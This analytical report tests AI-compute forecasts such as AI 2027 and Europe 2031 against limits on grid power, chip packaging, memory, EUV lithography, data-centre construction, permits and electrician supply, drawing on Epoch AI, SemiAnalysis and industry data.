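Critics often compare the growth rates of data centre demand and grid capacity, but the strain on the grid also depends on how much of its capacity data centres already use. The insurance broker Howden, whose analysis Arshad cites, found that power supplied to US data centres had grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity had grown 2% a year. Data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so a 19% increase in their demand amounts to about 1% of the grid, or half of one year's expansion. At the same growth rates, they would take about 11% by 2030, and their growth in the following year would use up that year's entire expansion.

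### Waiting times

The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for large US data centres by 2030, according to Kitson. New gas plants need turbines, and *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, reports from the IEA's work that the wait for one is about five years. The wait for transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, is two to three years. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers have been cautious about building new factories.

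A turbine ordered in December 2026 would therefore arrive around the end of 2031. A scenario that requires large new gas plants by 2030 depends mostly on turbines already ordered, although developers can also use smaller engines or second-hand machines. This makes manufacturers' order books one of the best available tests of a scenario set before 2031.

Grid connections vary more by location. The IEA's slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), chart the waits for connections, new transmission lines and equipment on a scale that runs to six years. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that a grid has thousands of connected parts, so additions require careful study. US utilities are also out of practice after about 25 years of little growth in demand. Arshad reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of data-centre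 projects to miss developers' one-to-two-year schedules. Permits and local opposition also cause delays.

### Ways round the queue

Developers have several ways to avoid waiting for a full grid connection. The published totals for these methods mostly cover plans and projections, and give little information on how much power each has delivered so far.

| | Plans and construction | IEA projection for 2030 |
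|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | 70 gigawatts proposed, 5.6 under construction | 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas |
| Batteries at data centres | no total given | 20 to 25 gigawatts |
| Small nuclear reactors | 45 gigawatts under contract | no total given |
| Flexible connections and better use of existing grids | up to 1,600 gigawatts of queued projects of all kinds | no total given |

On-site gas is the main substitute for the grid, but only 8% of the proposed on-site capacity is under construction. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of US on-site gas projects have started construction or land clearing. Both figures may be right if many of those sites are still clearing land, or if the projects that started first are small.

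A site that depends on its own gas plant needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. If the projected 15 to 27 gigawatts are generator capacity, they would reliably supply about 9 to 21 gigawatts of data centres. Developers also need turbines from the same manufacturers as everyone else, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster.

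Howden estimates that if data centres kept to their present 5% of US grid capacity, they would need about 110 gigawatts from outside the grid by 2030, at least four times the IEA's projection for on-site gas. Howden considers this unlikely. More plausibly, data centres will take a larger share of the grid.

Batteries generate no electricity, but they can change when a data centre draws it from the grid. The load of an AI data centre can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and batteries absorb those swings. They can also supply the site for a few hours when the grid is under most strain, so a grid operator may be able to offer an earlier connection on the condition that it can cut the site's grid supply at peak times.

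This kind of flexibility could matter more than new generators, because grids are built for a peak that occurs in only a few hours of the year. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues. But AI would get only part of that, and a company with a flexible connection has to accept that some of its chips will occasionally stand idle. Small reactors are unlikely to contribute much before 2030, however much capacity is under contract.

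### Single training runs and the 100-gigawatt cluster

Developers can also split a training run between several sites, so that no single grid has to supply all the power. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, according to Epoch AI, which studied training's power needs with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

Epoch AI and EPRI's projection starts from the largest training runs at the time, which drew more than 100 megawatts. The computing used in such runs has grown four to five times a year. Their power use grows more slowly, because chips become 26 to 40% more efficient each year and longer runs spread the same computing over more days. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the length of runs to grow by only 10 to 20% a year from now on, since companies don't want to wait too long for a new model. For example, if computing grows 4.5 times a year,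 dividing by 1.4 for efficiency and 1.15 for length gives power growth of about 2.8 times a year.

Their full range is growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would put the largest training run at 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they say the upper end in particular may not be feasible. They also think AI capacity could plausibly exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide by then, including more than 50 in the United States.

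Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projects a single training cluster drawing about 100 gigawatts in 2030. That is six times the top of the range for one training run, and about as much as Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible for all AI worldwide. Going from 0.1 to 100 gigawatts in five years would require power to grow about fourfold a year, compared with 2.2-fold in the past.

A 100-gigawatt AI cluster probably could not be powered in 2030, given the five-year wait for turbines. Spreading it over many sites would make grid connections easier to find, but it would still need the same total power. Even if the world had as much AI capacity as Europe 2031 forecasts, this one project would take a third of it. A cluster of the same size would be much harder to rule out several years later.

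### What capacity records can rule out

Capacity records are most useful for checking claims about a particular place in the near future. If a scenario requires a five-gigawatt data centre in Texas next year and satellite images show an empty field, the scenario is wrong.

Grid and satellite records are much weaker evidence about total capacity than about individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public information on more than 500 systems and estimated that these made up only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Adding up the known sites could therefore miss 90% of the total. If a scenario's data centres aren't on such a list, that is no reason to think they don't exist.

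Chip sales figures cover nearly all the hardware, but they don't show where it is or whether it has power. An auditor can combine them with site records, taking the known sites as a minimum for what could be running and the chips sold as a rough maximum. A scenario with more AI capacity in 2026 than manufacturers have sold chips for has a serious problem, even if its data centres are secret.

Grid and satellite records contain much less evidence about the years after about 2031, because companies have not yet chosen most of the sites or ordered most of the equipment. High power prices would also give manufacturers a reason to expand. To test a scenario set in the mid-2030s, an auditor therefore has to estimate how fast factories could increase their output of turbines, transformers, solar panels and batteries, and today's waiting times are little help in estimating this.

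## Chips, packaging and memory: what supply-chain models allow

A data centre with power still needs chips, and chip factories take longer to build than data centres do. In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. Chip output over the next few years therefore depends mostly on factories and machines that already exist or are under construction, which an auditor can count.

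### From a stock of chips to factory output

In AI 2027, factories make 60 million H100-equivalents during 2027. Dean expected the standard chip by then to be Nvidia's Rubin, with six times the performance of an H100, so 10 million Rubins would match that output.

The processors for the scenario's 60 million H100-equivalents need 25 million pieces of silicon the size of an H100, or about 900,000 wafers at 28 working pieces per wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates world output of suitable wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its two most advanced production lines (3 and 5 nanometre) by the price of a wafer, then adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. The total for 2025 is 3.8 million, so the scenario needs less than a quarter of that year's output.

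TSMC then mounts each processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS. This layer is also cut from a wafer and has to be larger than the processor, so packaging uses more wafers than the processors do. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 560,000 packaging wafers and 380,000 processor wafers in 2025. At the same ratio, the scenario needs 1.3 million packaging wafers. Industry reports put TSMC's capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 a month by the end of 2026, or about 1.2 million a year, which is slightly less than the scenario needs. If capacity grew by another 43% during 2027, as the reports imply for 2026, the requirement ratio would be about 0.9.

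If each Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in eight stacks, like Nvidia's B300, ten million of them would need 80 million stacks, or 2.9 billion gigabytes. The world market for this memory was $35 billion in 2025. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI gives for an older type, $35 billion would have bought 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes. The scenario would therefore need about as much memory as manufacturers sold in 2025.

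This result depends heavily on the chip assumed. A B300 has the same amount of memory as that chip, but only about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. If the chips of 2027 had as much memory per unit of performance as the B300, they would need 6.9 billion gigabytes, and memory supply would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year from 2025.

The last step is lithography. According to Patel, a 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 900,000 wafers need 18 million passes. Memory and the other chips in a server also need EUV, and Patel's figures imply a total of about 33 million passes. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year. The scenario would need about 55 of the 250 to 300 machines that existed in early 2026.

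| Input | Needed for 60 million H100-equivalents | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 0.9 million | 3.8 million made in 2025 |
| Packaging wafers | 1.3 million | 1.2 million a year at the end of 2026 |
| Memory | 80 million stacks (2.9 billion gigabytes) | 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes sold in 2025 |
| EUV machines | 55 | 250 to 300 in early 2026 |

Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between finishing a processor wafer and selling the chip, and installation then takes at least three months. For a chip to be running at the end of December 2027, its wafer must therefore be finished by about July.

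### How AI 2027 forecast supply

Dean's supply model multiplies two annual growth factors. Chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for the same area of silicon, and factories make 1.65 times as much AI silicon each year. The product is 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

The growth factor of 1.35 a year continues a historical trend, and Dean compared it with Nvidia's plans. Rubin was due to have six times the performance of an H100 from 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of silicon would therefore rise 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

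The 1.65 is the growth rate of packaging and memory, which Dean expected to run short first. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and the company planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and double capacity each year, but divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make. The memory estimate uses the same two figures, so its agreement with the packaging estimate isn't independent evidence for 1.65.

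Dean calculated that even if AI's share of TSMC's advanced capacity doubled every year from 3% in 2023, it would reach no more than about 40% in 2027, so wafers become a constraint later in the forecast. Until then, AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing wafers. Afterwards they increasingly have to wait for new factories, which is why Dean's growth rate falls to 1.25.

### What the factories delivered

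Epoch AI's chip-sales data are the best public check on this forecast, although the upper end of the error range for an individual chip is typically twice the lower end.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 7 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2024, including about 5 million in 2024. The total reached about 20 million by the end of 2025, so companies sold about 13 million that year. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026.

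| Million H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | From Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2024 | 5 | about 5 |
| Output in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Output in 2026 | 25 | about 33, if growth continues |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 | about 53 |

Output has therefore been somewhat ahead of AI 2027, though the gap for 2025 is well within the error of the data. The 2026 figure could turn out too high, because growth may have slowed recently, although the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chip shipments through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

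Dean was right about which inputs would run short. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 to 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity around the end of 2024. TSMC then nearly doubled that capacity, and the designers' share fell to about 84%. Their share of high-bandwidth memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. They used only 10 to 12% of advanced processor wafers in 2025, close to the 12% that yearly doubling from 3% in 2023 would have given.

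The memory figures also help explain why output beat the forecast. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew 1.9-fold in 2025, but the four designers' spending on it grew 2.6-fold because their share of the market also rose. Their share rose partly because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled memory until December 2024. Almost no high-bandwidth memory is left for the designers to take from other buyers, so from now on their supply can grow only as fast as total production.

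### The memory shortage

Total memory production will probably grow slowly until 2028. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, resuming only after prices rose. Patel expects no significant new factories before late 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027 and reports that all three manufacturers have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

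Until then, the extra memory has to come mainly from existing factories, many of which supply phones and computers. High-bandwidth memory is ordinary memory (DRAM) made in a form that takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so phone makers must give up three or four gigabytes for every one that AI gains. In March, Patel said that DRAM prices had tripled, and forecast that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. The cheapest phones, which contain the least memory, would lose the most sales, so the total memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than sales.

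Memory is therefore the most doubtful of the four inputs for AI 2027. The scenario's 60 million H100-equivalents are feasible if new chips need much less memory per unit of performance than the B300. If they don't, memory makers have to raise output by more than half in each of two years, mostly without new factories.

### The lithography ceiling

Patel expects EUV machines to become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029. ASML can make about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and just over 100 by 2030. It can't increase output faster mainly because of its suppliers. Each machine contains about 18 specialised mirrors and lenses, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss work on them.

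Patel estimates the number of machines per gigawatt from the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips: 55,000 at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million passes, and the rest bring the total to about 2 million. At 590,000 passes per machine, that requires 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. With 700 machines at the end of the decade, the industry could make chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres each year if it made nothing else.

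Europe 2031 adds up this yearly flow to get a ceiling of 780 to 870 gigawatts for 2026 to 2031, which an auditor can check by counting machine-years. The table starts from Patel's figure of 250 to 300 existing machines and assumes deliveries of 70, 80, 90, 95 and 100 in the following years. Patel gave the figures of 70, 80 and 100, while 90 and 95 are interpolated.

| Machines at the start of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Machine-years |
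|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 320 | 400 | 490 | 585 | 685 | 2,730 |
| High | 300 | 370 | 450 | 540 | 635 | 735 | 3,030 |

Dividing by 3.5 gives 780 and 866 gigawatts, so the published range is correct if all six years count in full.

ASML has since raised its plans. With its second-quarter results in 2026, the company announced that it would expand capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to capitalregimeintelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. From a base of 70, that would mean 91 machines instead of 80. The 11 extra machines would add only about 13 gigawatts by the end of 2031, because machines delivered earlier would do most of the work up to then. If ASML kept expanding by 30% every year, the ceiling would rise by about 100 gigawatts, or 13%.

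The figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt matters far more, and it is probably too high. At Europe 2031's current growth rate, the world adds about 36 gigawatts in 2026. By Patel's figure, this would occupy 126 machines, or 42 to 50% of all that exist. Yet the main AI designers used only about a tenth of advanced processor wafers in 2025, and Patel says factory space, not EUV, is the main limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027.

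Dean's forecast for 2027 also implies a lower number, about 27,000 processor wafers per gigawatt compared with Patel's 61,000. The sales data for 2025 give a similar result, since the 380,000 wafers that the four designers used went into chips that would need very roughly 13 gigawatts, or 29,000 wafers per gigawatt. Patel's total may include the central processors and networking chips that Nvidia sells with Rubin, many of which are also moving to 3 nanometres. That would explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. If a gigawatt needed half as many processor wafers and the same amount of memory, the rate would fall to about 2.5 machines per gigawatt and the ceiling would rise by 40%.

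### From 435 gigawatts to 300

The lithography limit has already changed one forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected the world to have 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. A May 2026 draft of Europe 2031's forecast cites a newer, then unpublished AI Futures Project figure of 300 gigawatts. Europe 2031 fitted a curve to that projection to get its 373 gigawatts for 2031. The final version of Europe 2031's forecast attributes the slower growth mainly to EUV machines.

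A machine-year count for 2026 to 2030 shows the effect of this limit. The machines could make enough chips for 584 to 656 gigawatts, of which AI would get 292 to 328 if it received half. The old forecast needed 405 gigawatts on top of the existing 30, so its requirement ratio was 1.23 to 1.39. The new one needs 270, for a ratio of 0.82 to 0.92. Excluding chips finished too late in 2030 to be running by year-end would raise both ratios by about a tenth.

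However, whether the old forecast passes depends on Patel's rate and on AI's share of the machines. At 2.5 machines per gigawatt, half the EUV capacity would be enough for 409 to 459 gigawatts, so the 435-gigawatt forecast would just pass. It would also just pass at Patel's original rate if AI got 70% of the machines. The limited supply of EUV machines is a good reason to expect slower growth, but it doesn't show that 435 gigawatts was impossible.

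Passing the EUV check is also weaker evidence for the new forecast than it seems, because the AI Futures Project had already lowered its projection because of lithography. Europe 2031 therefore tested the forecast against a limit that had already influenced it.

The evidence for the 300-gigawatt figure is mostly second-hand, but the project's newest scenario is consistent with it. The inspection threshold in *AI 2040: Plan A* implies about 280 million H100-equivalents around 2029. These would need about 130 gigawatts if efficiency follows Dean's trend, or nearly 230 under the wider definition of data-centre power used for Europe 2031's starting figure. Growth of 30% in the following year would bring the larger figure to 300. This supports the 300-gigawatt figure only weakly, because the scenario includes a treaty that restricts computing.

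The revision is mainly a delay. If growth continued at about 25% a year after 2031, the world would pass 435 gigawatts during 2032, roughly two years later than the AI Futures Project first expected. A scenario whose events depend on a certain amount of hardware could still hold with later dates.

### Private data and the limits of substitution

Much of the information behind these models is private or indirect. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' estimates for the end of each year. For memory, it divides SK Hynix's or Micron's revenue by an outside firm's estimate of that company's market share. The results are still useful. Epoch AI's count of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers is 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, and its estimate of Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 is within 3% of JP Morgan's. But analysts in this industry often rely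 on the same reports, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

The models also treat each input as fixed, although companies can often substitute another. If newer chips became scarce enough, AI companies could use the 7-nanometre chips that TSMC makes in its older factories. Patel thinks this could happen but doubts that it would add much. Older technology fits less computing onto each chip, so an AI model has to run on more chips, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one.

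Ordinary DRAM would provide more gigabytes per wafer than high-bandwidth memory, but only 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second along the length of chip edge where a high-bandwidth stack delivers about 2.5. The processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Customers might accept slower answers at a lower price from AI agents that work unattended, though Patel sees little demand for that so far.

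High prices should eventually bring more supply, because buyers can afford to pay much more for equipment. The 3.5 EUV machines that Patel assigns to a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre, so paying ASML double would add only about 2% to the cost. Higher prices have less effect in the short run, because building factories and training specialist workers takes years. A supply model is therefore most reliable for the next two or three years and tends to underestimate what manufacturers could do after that. Memory makers are also working on DRAM with vertically stacked cells, which would produce far more memory from each EUV pass and which Patel expects around the end of the decade or early in the next.

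Chinese production is the largest omission from the count of EUV machine-years. China can't buy EUV machines, so its factories make AI chips with older ASML equipment. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Europe 2031 puts China at about 15% of world capacity in 2031, or 56 gigawatts. If half of that came from chips made without EUV, EUV machines would need to supply 28 gigawatts less, a reduction of about 8%.

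Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not yet to make them in quantity. ASML took five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production. If China took as long, its EUV machines would matter little to a scenario set in 2030 but could matter a great deal to the later years of *AI 2040: Plan A*.

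## Sites, permits and construction workers: what project records show

Several companies track data-centre projects through public filings and satellite images. Ideally, their records show when a project was announced, received permits, broke ground, first drew power and reached full capacity. An auditor can use these dates to judge whether a scenario's data centres could be ready in time.

### How long projects take

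Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. It infers the start of operation from documents or images, and by default assumes it comes 150 days after the roof is finished. Companies' own dates are hard to compare, because some call a site operational when it has power and others only when the computers are running.

The largest AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers the seven US sites of a $500 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Six of them, each 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts, have both a start date and a projected completion date. These six should take 2¼ to 3¼ years to build, with a median of three years.

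Work on a data centre also begins long before the land is cleared. In some cases, more than four years pass between buying the land and delivering it, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

Most dates in the next table come from these two sources. The estimates for Shackelford County's first building are from SynMax, a satellite-imagery company, as cited in Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*.

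| Site | Gigawatts | Construction | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | about 0.15 | 2024 | finished in 122 days |
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | 1.2 | from spring 2024 | 0.6 running by April 2026 |
| New Jersey (Nebius) | 0.05 (first phase) | from March 2025 | due September 2025, finished early 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Stargate) | 2.0 | from summer 2025 | first building due late 2026, may slip to late 2027 |
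| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Stargate) | 2.2 | from late 2025 | first power due late 2026, may slip to 2029 |
| Abilene expansion | 0.9 | not started by OpenAI | OpenAI dropped it, and Microsoft took an adjacent site |

Colossus 1 is a poor guide to how fast a company can build on an empty field, because xAI put its first 100,000 H100s in an existing warehouse. The Nebius site is a better guide. Its developer promised 50 megawatts within months, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than the building took to put up. The project was late, but it still took only ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues consider very fast.

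SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 US projects due in 2025, totalling 9 gigawatts. The median project took five months less than SynMax's older data would have predicted, and large sites often took no longer than small ones. SynMax attributes this to standard designs and prefabricated parts. In one case, Meta installed chips in industrial tents while the permanent building was still being built.

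These durations cover only projects that broke ground, so they are subject to survivorship bias. Nearly 600 US projects, with more than 30 gigawatts of capacity, originally had 2026 opening dates. By April, SynMax thought about 200 of them, with about 10 gigawatts, were likely to open on time. Applying the typical construction time to every announced project would therefore give about three times the 2026 capacity that SynMax thought likely.

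### The forecast that half would be late

In early 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, predicted that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year would not open by year-end. Sightline tracked 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts that developers had announced since January 2024. About 140 of these, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. Developers were building only about 5 gigawatts of this. They had announced the other 11 but not started construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months.

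A project counts as delayed here if it misses the year its developer gave, whether it opens in January 2027 or in 2029. Sightline also had the previous year's record, which showed that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late. Cancellations were much rarer. There were nine, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year*.

Sightline's own figures are hard to reconcile. If 30 to 50% of the 16 gigawatts is late, then 8 to 11 gigawatts opens on time, so developers had to start and finish 3 to 6 gigawatts in about ten months. More likely, they had already started more than Sightline knew about. Knuhtsen and colleagues found from satellite images that the two largest US builders alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Sightline's total for 2025 is also lower than another estimate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)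 gives that total as nearly 6 gigawatts worldwide, while SynMax has about 11 for the United States alone. Sightline's list begins with announcements from 2024, so it probably misses many sites that developers planned earlier.

Secrecy makes project lists less complete. The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, but Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta and Stargate don't share their timelines. Even Epoch AI's site database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing (*AI data centers*).

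Project records can also overstate what will be built. Developers often announce several sites at once to see which gets permits and power first, and some announce sites without a customer or any equipment on order. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of the data-centre requests as phantom demand.

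The share of capacity that is late therefore depends heavily on which announcements an analyst believes. If 10 gigawatts opens in the United States in 2026, as SynMax expects, two-thirds of the 30 gigawatts that developers first claimed would be late, but only a sixth of the 12 gigawatts in Sightline's US figures would be.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim that half is late because their own forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months for the largest companies' own sites, and by less than 5% for rented ones. But they had left out most of the doubtful projects from the start, so later delays to those projects could not change the forecast. Its stability doesn't prove it is accurate, and Knuhtsen and colleagues also sell the forecast.

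Other reports gave similar numbers. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) describes a white paper from a research programme funded by the commodities broker Marex. SynMax used satellite images to predict that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late, though Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* notes that the companies denied it. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, credits the firm Currence with a July report, but the report's 777 projects and gigawatt figures match Sightline's from the winter, so that headline did not come from a new count.

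### What had happened by the autumn

US data-centre capacity had grown by nearly 30% since the start of the year by late November, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). But at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused during the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The final share of late capacity won't be known until after December.

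That is still a problem for scenarios that require capacity to double. In Epoch AI's terms, AI 2027 needs about 22 gigawatts of new AI capacity in the United States in 2026, twice what SynMax expects for data centres of all kinds. The 22 gigawatts is a full-power figure, so the actual need is smaller. Chip sales are growing fast enough for AI 2027, so either many chips will sit unused until buildings are ready, or companies are using them to replace older servers in existing data centres. An auditor should look for chips in storage before concluding that buildings are the binding constraint.

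### Permits and local votes

The New Mexico site shows how permits can delay even a project with plenty of money. Its developers planned two gas power plants and applied for a permit for each as a minor source of pollution, which required each plant to emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They then ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments.

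In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May federal regulators opened a full review, so the pipeline could not open in August as planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029. 정 reports that Oracle told its partners in September that power might be late, but kept its official schedule.

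Local opposition has since become a national political issue. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. DCD's *NBC exit poll* reports that 56% of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Goldman Sachs still thinks another 52 gigawatts of data centres could open in the United States in 2028, but warns that policy changes after the elections could reduce growth.

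An auditor can't work out from the number of measures how many gigawatts they affect. Before the vote, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that most bans covered places where nobody was building. Four Indiana counties with a ban had no data centres, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. This may be less true of the November measures, since voters are more likely to organise against an actual project.

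Developers can often move a project because they hold land in several places. Many withdraw a proposal before a public vote and apply again in a friendlier county. When OpenAI gave up its Abilene expansion, it directed the capacity to other sites, and Microsoft began a 900-megawatt project next door. Construction has also shifted between regions, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia in the first half of 2026, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on the property firm's market data.

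But a company that moves has to get new permits and a new power supply. If that takes two years, the new site will be too late for a scenario set in 2027, but the delay will barely affect one set in 2032. Moving also becomes harder if restrictions spread to the places with spare power.

### How many workers a gigawatt needs

Project databases rarely include headcounts, so an auditor has to estimate labour from costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of this, which leaves roughly $9.5 billion for the building, land, equipment and construction labour. If we assume that a quarter of that goes to workers, and that each costs $150,000 a year including overtime and benefits, a gigawatt takes about 16,000 worker-years.

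The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene campus provides a rough check. According to press reports from September 2025, more than 6,000 people were on the site. If the average over 2¼ years was between 3,000 and 6,000, construction takes about 5,600 to 11,000 worker-years per gigawatt. The table below uses 10,000 worker-years per gigawatt and assumes 40% of the workers are electricians. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 819,000 electricians in 2024.

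| US additions in one year | Gigawatts | Workers | Electricians | Share of all US electricians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax, 2025 | 11 | 110,000 | 44,000 | 5% |
| AI 2027 in 2027, Dean's definition of power | 26 | 260,000 | 104,000 | 13% |
| AI 2027 in 2027, Epoch AI's definition | 45 | 450,000 | 180,000 | 22% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2028 | 52 | 520,000 | 208,000 | 25% |

Europe 2031 also implies about 52 gigawatts of US additions in its last year. All these figures could be off by half in either direction, and they exclude people already working on the next year's sites.

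An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so most electricians who qualify in 2027 started in 2022 or 2023. The extra 60,000 to 136,000 electricians that AI 2027 requires would therefore have to come mainly from other building work or from abroad. Enough electricians exist to meet the scenario's needs, but whoever hires them would have to outbid their current employers. Europe 2031 allows more time, because apprentices who start now will qualify by 2031.

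Employers already complain of shortages. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, by the data-centre services company Introl, puts the construction industry's shortage at 439,000 workers. *Billions cannot buy time*, from index.vn, reports that labour costs have risen by as much as 30% in remote areas and mentions electricians and pipefitters in particular. Higher pay would add little to the cost of a data centre, since labour makes up less than a tenth of it on the assumptions above. Developers can also order prefabricated sections, which moves some of the work into factories.

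### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly, even if investors remained willing to pay. It reasoned that investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they will expand about tenfold at a time and wait for the results. It also argued that each tenfold expansion would have a longer lead time than the last, because it would require a kind of construction that smaller ones did not.

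| Company's investment in computing | What it has to do | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 0.5 |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 |
| $30 billion | have a chip factory upgraded | 2 |
| $300 billion | have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 |

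Lead times therefore grow by about a year with each tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing in 2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves it to about 2035. Epoch AI said the effect could be half as large, since companies can hurry or start on permits before they have funding. It also said it had not considered the time needed to train workers, which could make the effect larger.

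If a company starts one site every year and each takes three years to complete, it waits three years for the first and then opens one a year. Longer lead times therefore delay growth, but they reduce it permanently only if investors wait for results from one site before they pay for the next.

Stargate's builders broke ground at six more sites between summer 2025 and early 2026, before Abilene was finished. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide up to $105 billion in financing and computing support for another OpenAI campus, in Ohio. According to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026), the campus will start at 4.25 gigawatts, with the first capacity due from 2028.

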